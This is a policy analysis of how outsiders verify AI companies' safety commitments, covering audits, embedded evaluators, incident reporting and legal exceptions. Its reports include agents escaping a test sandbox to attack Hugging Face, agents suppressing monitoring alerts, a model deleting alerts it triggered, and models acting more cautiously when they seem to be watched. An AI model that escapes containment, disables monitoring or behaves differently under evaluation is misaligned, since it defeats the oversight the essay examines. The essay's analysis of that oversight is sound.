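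The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie report of November 2026, are more sympathetic to the law. They see a dilemma for officials, who may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later.

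They also think California has to strengthen its pool of evaluators and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Much depends on early choices, such as how detailed a safety framework must be and how officials decide which incident reports are urgent. If the state accepts vague frameworks, even skilled auditors will have little to check. One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that the same few experts move between the companies and their overseers, though this doesn't discredit the report's advice.

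A developer can produce each of the usual kinds of evidence without the conduct it stands for:

| Observable condition | Target practice | What a verifier sees | How they can come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Managing risks by rules set in advance | The published text | The rules are vague, or the company reinterprets them |
| System card | Thorough testing before release | Selected results | The tests were rushed or covered another version |
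| Incident reports | Noticing and disclosing failures | The incidents reported | Poor monitoring leaves little to report |
| Security certificate | Protecting weights and containing models | The certificate and its scope | The scope leaves out the riskiest systems |
| Outside audit | Following the framework | The auditor's opinion | The company restricts access or picks a lenient auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Safe conduct inside the company | The findings they may publish | The company chooses what they see or redacts it |
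| Whistleblower protection | Letting staff report dangers | The policy and any complaints | Staff are too afraid to use it |

### Frameworks and what companies did

Most safety frameworks consist of if-then rules that require the company to apply a certain safeguard if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Once a law requires every large developer to publish a framework, publication no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, so a verifier has to compare the framework with what the company did.

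In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher makes that comparison for four companies, using cases from the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. One case, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, depended on how to read an ambiguous sentence.

xAI's framework of August 2025 had an unusually clear rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but also says it is just below the threshold, so it is presumably the share of lies.) The number made the first breach easy for outsiders to spot. It also gives developers a target, and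 a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51% of the time.

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, the model it supposedly ran on, had scored 31.1%. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. That is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it from test scores and a spokesperson's answers alone.

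The main issue in Anthropic's case is which of its safety frameworks counts, rather than whether it broke one. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed commitments. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this document defines risk levels but ties no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

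In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, his account suggests that if-then rules give companies an incentive not to find the dangers that would trigger safeguards, and that this incentive grows as the safeguards become more burdensome.

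The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases can't show how often companies follow their frameworks. Gallagher also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 and found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

### Four days to test a model

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

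Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 1,000, and an evaluator can run and review 125 conversations a day. The evaluator would have a 39% chance of seeing the problem at least once in four days, and a 92% chance in 20 days. A developer could truthfully write "no dangerous answers found" in its system card after either test, so a reader needs to know how many conversations the evaluator ran.

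More time helps less if the model behaves differently during tests. In August 2026, Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's work when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this finds problems only after they have occurred.

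Tests just before release also come too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, and that the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by questioning the model. The main example is an incident that a test of the finished model could not have caught. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

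Test results are still useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

### Incidents the developer doesn't notice

An incident report is meant to show that a developer notices and discloses its failures. But OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only after Hugging Face told it, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The attack had lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims.

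A low count of reported incidents can mean that a developer has few incidents or that it fails to notice many of them. Suppose company A has 10 serious incidents a year and notices 80% of them, while company B has 40 and notices 10%. If both report everything they notice, A will file eight reports and B will file four, so B will look safer even though it has four times as many incidents.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Some of those incidents may have come to light because OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July and notifying the organisations they affected. A regulator that treated every report as an offence would discourage such reviews. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes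 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. If so, even a company that wants to report everything may have gaps in its records.

OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory faces this challenge, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and worked constructively with the state. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation. The state is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. That could cost the company far more than a fine under SB 53.

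### What an auditor needs

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe what a serious audit would require. The project's lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and the co-authors include staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably do some of the auditing. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

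| Level | Basis of the auditor's conclusions | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about particular systems | Best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
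| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Until AAL-4 becomes feasible, a clean audit can't rule out that the company deceived the auditor. This will also be true of the yearly audits Illinois will require from 2028, unless the methods improve by then.

For the higher levels, auditors would need to interview staff and see how a model works internally, how the company trained it and allocates its compute, and what its records show about safety decisions. Chiodo thinks the interviews matter most. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, because nobody can find anything in them without people to explain them. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality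 agreement.

They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as happens in financial auditing.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. In American financial auditing, a nonprofit board writes the accounting rules under the supervision of a federal regulator, and Gallagher would like something similar for AI. If companies write their own rules, an auditor can confirm only that they followed them, and the rules may be weak. Dean Ball, the Carnegie report's adviser who joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define good standards. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers shouldn't write the technical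 details but doesn't think the companies should either.

Auditors need to publish their conclusions and keep them up to date. Brundage and colleagues would accept a redacted public version if the board, and in some cases the regulator, got the full one. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, so each report should state when it stops being valid.

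Security certificates have the same problem. A certificate covers only the systems the assessor examined, as they were at the time. A company could certify the service its customers use but not the research environment where it tests its most capable models. An assessor who focused on keeping intruders out might also overlook how easily an AI agent could get out, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Six days inside OpenAI

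After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a third researcher examine its internal records. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC (2026). *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the researchers first had two days on site and, after two more invitations, six days in total. The three therefore had at most 18 person-days to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done.

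They couldn't read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More days on site would have solved the inquiry's access problem, but not its lack of capacity to analyze the material.

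The inquiry was still valuable. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, credits it with revealing the scale of the incident. The public would otherwise have had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

### Evaluators with a desk

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, partly to confirm whether a slowdown was real. He offered them the right to publish and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

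Anthropic soon announced its first partner, Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Later that month, OpenAI published its principles for assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it could also delay other bad news.

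On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The known terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; how well its monitors work | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
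| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier tests. OpenAI approves the staff members, decides each request for further access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which is a clever condition because outsiders can see a refusal even when they can't see the material. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and this restriction is more damaging because the July attack came from models that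 OpenAI had not released. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, but the public won't.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule in Apollo's contract. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which would let readers know that something was missing but not what it was.

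Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the contracts because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but agrees that they don't fulfil the pledge.

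Fuller access can make auditors less independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors a desk among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo imagines them going to Friday drinks and finding it hard to criticise people who have become friends. A six-week pilot makes such friendships less likely, but it also gives auditors less time to learn how the company works.

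Amodei's proposal also let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but Anthropic could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose. That seems too strong, because an auditor shouldn't publish a working method for a cyberattack. Someone other than the company could decide what is too sensitive to publish, but none of the contracts appears to arrange this for the public version.

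### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a company for money has a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded work, and Accenture also has a business deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company mentioned the potential conflict of interest in its press release. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

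Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the compute and provides devices and office space. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it gets access to their products without paying for all the computing it uses. METR says that this arrangement and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship". A company that can withdraw access has some influence over an evaluator even if it pays the evaluator nothing.

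Donors have reduced the financial pressure. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it examines employ thousands. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which no nonprofit of that size can provide for several companies at once.

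Governments could change who chooses the evaluators. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. In September, Newsom signed one bill that sets up a framework for such organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. A federal bill introduced in July also includes such organisations. A licensed evaluator could lose its licence for being too lenient, but if the company still chose and paid the evaluator, it would have to weigh that risk against losing the client.

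### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Their account of the reason differs from OpenAI's.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

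OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also says that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. It hasn't publicly explained what else they did. After the dismissals, OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in an open letter from the three, including continued work with outside evaluators. It signed the four contracts the following month.

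Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee who works closely with an outside investigator may well break a rule on confidential information, and a company tired of his warnings may enforce that rule more strictly than usual. California's whistleblower protection may not settle the dispute, because it covers disclosures of a serious danger or a violation, whereas Korbak says he was doing his ordinary job.

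Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage others from speaking out. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. If such fear halved each person's 2% chance of reporting in the earlier example of a violation known to 50 people, the chance of at least one report would fall from about 64% to 39%.

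Apollo's evaluators will start work a few months after OpenAI dismissed an employee who says he lost his job for talking to METR. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee with something to report would therefore have to let the company know about it first.

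## Exceptions in AI rules and how they become loopholes

Any rule based on an observable condition covers some harmless cases. A model can take 10^25 FLOP to train and still be mediocre, and a start-up may struggle with paperwork that Google could easily handle. Lawmakers therefore write exceptions into their rules, and companies do the same in their safety frameworks.

Every exception depends on a fact that entitles someone to use it. A verifier can check some of these facts easily, such as a company's revenue. But suppose a law requires extra testing for all models above a compute threshold except those that aren't dangerous. Lawmakers chose compute because they couldn't measure danger, but the exception requires the verifier to measure it. The exception for smooth dogfish similarly brought back a weight ratio that Congress had just replaced for other sharks.

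Suppose 50 developers each have a model above the threshold, and 10 of the models are harmless. Without an exception, the law makes 10 developers do unnecessary testing. Now suppose all 50 claim the exception, and the regulator accepts nine of the ten honest claims. If it also accepts a tenth of the false ones, four models that needed testing go untested. If the developers control the evidence and the regulator accepts half of the false claims, 20 go untested, while the exception still spares nine developers unnecessary testing.

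### Company size

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same threshold to determine which developers need a yearly audit. The usual justification is that compliance has fixed costs, which burden small companies more. In August 2026, after OpenAI asked California to go further than SB 53, an expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. A revenue test reduces that risk because it exempts newcomers from the costliest duties.

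Regulators can check revenue fairly well, since companies already record it for investors and tax authorities. Counting affiliates' revenue also stops a company from qualifying for an exception by splitting into several small ones.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger. If 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, then 10^26 costs about $70 million, which a well-funded start-up can pay before it has any customers. Without cheating, such a company would be exempt from the safety framework requirement and from fines under SB 53, though it would still have to publish a transparency report in California.

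The test also lags behind fast-growing companies. If a developer earned $400 million in 2026 and passed $500 million in February 2027, it would become a large developer only in January 2028, almost eleven months after reaching the scale that the law is supposed to cover. According to Singer and colleagues, deciding which companies such rules should cover is one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

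### Modified models

Companies often adapt other developers' models, for example by fine-tuning an open model on legal documents. If every company that did this counted as a provider under the EU's AI Act, many small businesses would have to document models they hadn't built. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

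Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could use up to a third of that, about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, to modify it without becoming a provider. That is more than the 10^25 FLOP at which the law presumes that a new model has high-impact capabilities.

A modification can also change a model's capabilities a great deal with much less compute. The reinforcement learning that greatly improved R1-Zero's mathematics score used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A company that did the same to someone else's model would stay well under the limit. If each modification counts separately, three companies could each add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to the Llama model, one after another, and nearly double its training compute without any of them becoming a provider. The original developer can't do this through a contractor, because the guidelines count work done on the developer's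 behalf as part of the original model.

To check the exception, a verifier needs to know how much compute the modifier used and how much was used to train the original model. The modifier knows the first figure, but often only the original developer knows the second. If the modifier overestimates the original's compute by half, its allowance also grows by half. When the modifier can't know or estimate the original's compute, the guidelines instead set a fixed limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. This is sensible because the modifier no longer benefits from a missing record. The Commission could go further and always use the lower of the two limits.

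When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to use more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. Nearly every modifier therefore relies on this exception, and most are presumably harmless.

California's SB 53 has no such fraction. It adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original run, and one could read this as making a company a frontier developer if it slightly fine-tunes someone else's 10^26 FLOP model. That reading would close the gap for large modifications, but it would also cover many companies that pose little additional risk.

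### Arguing that a model is harmless

The AI Act by default classifies a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Article 52(2) lets the provider submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "due to its specific characteristics", exceptionally poses no such risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands.

The exception is useful when a model is far less capable than most models with the same FLOP count. This could happen if the developer wasted half its compute on a faulty training run, or trained the model almost entirely to translate between languages. Requiring the developer to evaluate such a model for systemic risks would take up both its time and the Commission's.

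But the exception depends on the absence of risk, and the whole chain of proxies exists because risk can't be observed directly. The most obvious evidence is test results, and the provider usually runs the tests. It could choose tests on which the model does badly or make the model underperform on purpose. The timing makes this worse, because the provider submits its arguments with its notification to the Commission, when it may not have finished training the model.

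A provider whose rebuttal the Commission accepts would escape the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how often this happens, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not a list of accepted rebuttals.

### Open models, research and tests

Article 53 of the AI Act exempts some models from its documentation duties if their licence allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution" and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The argument for the exemption is that outsiders can study an open model themselves. They can also read the licence and download the weights, so they can easily check whether a model meets the conditions.

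Developers of open models are exempt from writing documentation that would normally include the model's training compute. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk, which depends largely on whether its training compute passed 10^25 FLOP. The exemption therefore removes the record that would best show whether a developer qualifies for it. This problem is limited because anyone can count an open model's parameters, and if the developer also discloses the number of training tokens, outsiders can roughly estimate the compute.

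The Act's exception for research is harder to check. It covers models that a developer creates and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This protects university scientists, who would otherwise need legal advice before running an experiment. But whether research is a model's sole purpose depends on the developer's plans, and the model's weights don't show those plans. An AI company could call a powerful internal model a research model for months before deciding to sell it.

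SB 53 has a related exception for tests, which can exempt incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have to report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure how well they could hack. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, and California law did not require OpenAI to tell the state. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway.

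The exception is worded more narrowly than that outcome suggests. One type of reportable incident involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This makes sense, because developers would run fewer such tests if each success became an official incident. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and escaping the test environment was arguably a different behaviour. The attack may have gone unreported mainly because nobody was hurt.

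A developer could abuse this exception by claiming after an incident that it had been testing for it. Regulators could prevent this with little effort by requiring a dated description of each test before it starts, including which systems the model may touch. The developer would then have to report anything that happened outside that description, even if nobody was hurt.

### Redacted frameworks

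Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Some redactions are plainly justified, because a framework that listed every weakness in a company's defences would help thieves steal the model.

Readers can see that a passage has been redacted but can't check whether the stated reason is real. A developer could cite cybersecurity to redact a weak safeguard as easily as a strong one. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the developer to describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. The attorney general could later compare the two versions, and a developer that had redacted a passage dishonestly would break the law again by destroying the full text.

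Companies also publish summaries instead of full reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model's cyber safeguards in a public summary of an internal report and says the report contains details unsuitable for publication, such as information attackers could use. That is a reasonable ground for withholding them, but readers have to take OpenAI's word that the omitted details support the published conclusion.

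The attorney general may also have trouble getting unredacted documents. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those redactions don't come from SB 53's exception, which covers published documents. But if the allegation is true, keeping an unredacted file for five years may do little good until a court orders the company to hand it over.

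### What competitors do

Some safety frameworks let a company relax its own rules because of what other companies are doing. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

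Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved further in this direction. Earlier versions said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger level without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for such clauses is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, less careful developers may produce the same dangerous models a few months later. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would drop such commitments once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs wouldn't accept rules that reduce their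 returns.

Checking whether a competitor clause applies requires knowing what another company's unreleased models can do and how well that company protects them. The company invoking the clause can't see this any better than a regulator can, and usually sees less. It also has a strong motive to believe that its rivals are close behind. If three companies are within a few months of each other, none has a significant lead, so under Anthropic's approach none would have to pause, even though companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race.

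OpenAI's version is better because it requires a public announcement, which leaves a record, and requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer. But that minimum still depends on the other developer's safeguards, which could be very weak. If every company had the same clause, one reckless competitor would be enough to release all of them from most of their promises.

Some evidence suggests that these promises are weakening generally. KQED cites the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

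### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The rating applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI gave the model a High rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model could do this. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which no earlier model had done. In one, which simulates attacks on realistic networks, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI calls such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

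A High rating is supposed to trigger tighter security, safeguards against misuse by customers, help for defenders, and safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model on a large scale internally (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The dispute is about the misalignment safeguards. Misalignment here means a model works against its developers' intentions, for instance by hiding what it can do or sabotaging research.

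OpenAI wrote in a note near the end of the system card that it had recently realised its framework was "ambiguous". The wording could suggest that any internal deployment of a model with a High cyber rating requires these safeguards. OpenAI says it meant to require them only when the rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, so in its view the safeguards weren't required.

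The note matters because OpenAI hadn't put the safeguards in place. It monitored internal use, but checked the model's activity only afterwards. OpenAI concedes that this doesn't prevent harm in the way a formal safeguards report would require, although it thinks the monitoring suggests the model has a low tendency to misalignment.

#### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore violated SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group also argued OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, indicated no long-range autonomy.

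Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who also comment on AI safety, reached the same conclusion. All three are outside critics, and OpenAI knows better than they do what its drafters meant. But a framework that the public is supposed to rely on can't depend on intentions its drafters left out of the text. By OpenAI's own account, a reader could have understood the framework differently from how its drafters meant it.

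OpenAI could also easily have amended its framework before releasing the model. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics could then have attacked the new rule, but they would have had much less reason to call the release a violation.

#### Measuring autonomy

OpenAI acknowledges that it had no robust way to test long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI therefore claimed the exception on grounds that even it could not observe.

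Some evidence supports OpenAI. Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model a harder test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. It also did slightly worse than its predecessor at diagnosing real problems that had delayed OpenAI's research.

Other results in the same document point the other way. OpenAI writes that the simulated attacks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours, with new findings after 50 million tokens or more. In one simulated attack, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. This shows why someone might want strong safeguards before using the model widely inside the company, though it isn't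 evidence of misalignment, because the model was following instructions to hack.

These findings make it hard to rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long enough to be dangerous, though they don't prove it. In the same decision, OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both, it would probably have needed the safeguards.

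#### What happened next

Nolan reported that the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face had apparently worked on their own for days, which seemed to satisfy the autonomy condition. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now. The attack shows that later models had the ability, but it is much weaker evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

The framework's wording also made it debatable whether the attacking models had reached "Critical", the level above High. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought the models had reached it, but the definition involves finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

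By then it was also less clear which document the law applied to, because in May OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises in this framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers for the three major releases that followed, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and said the new framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. This allegation is easier to check than the one about autonomy, because anyone can search a system card for a tier.

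California has not publicly taken action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The state opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, while continuing to monitor compliance across the AI industry (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

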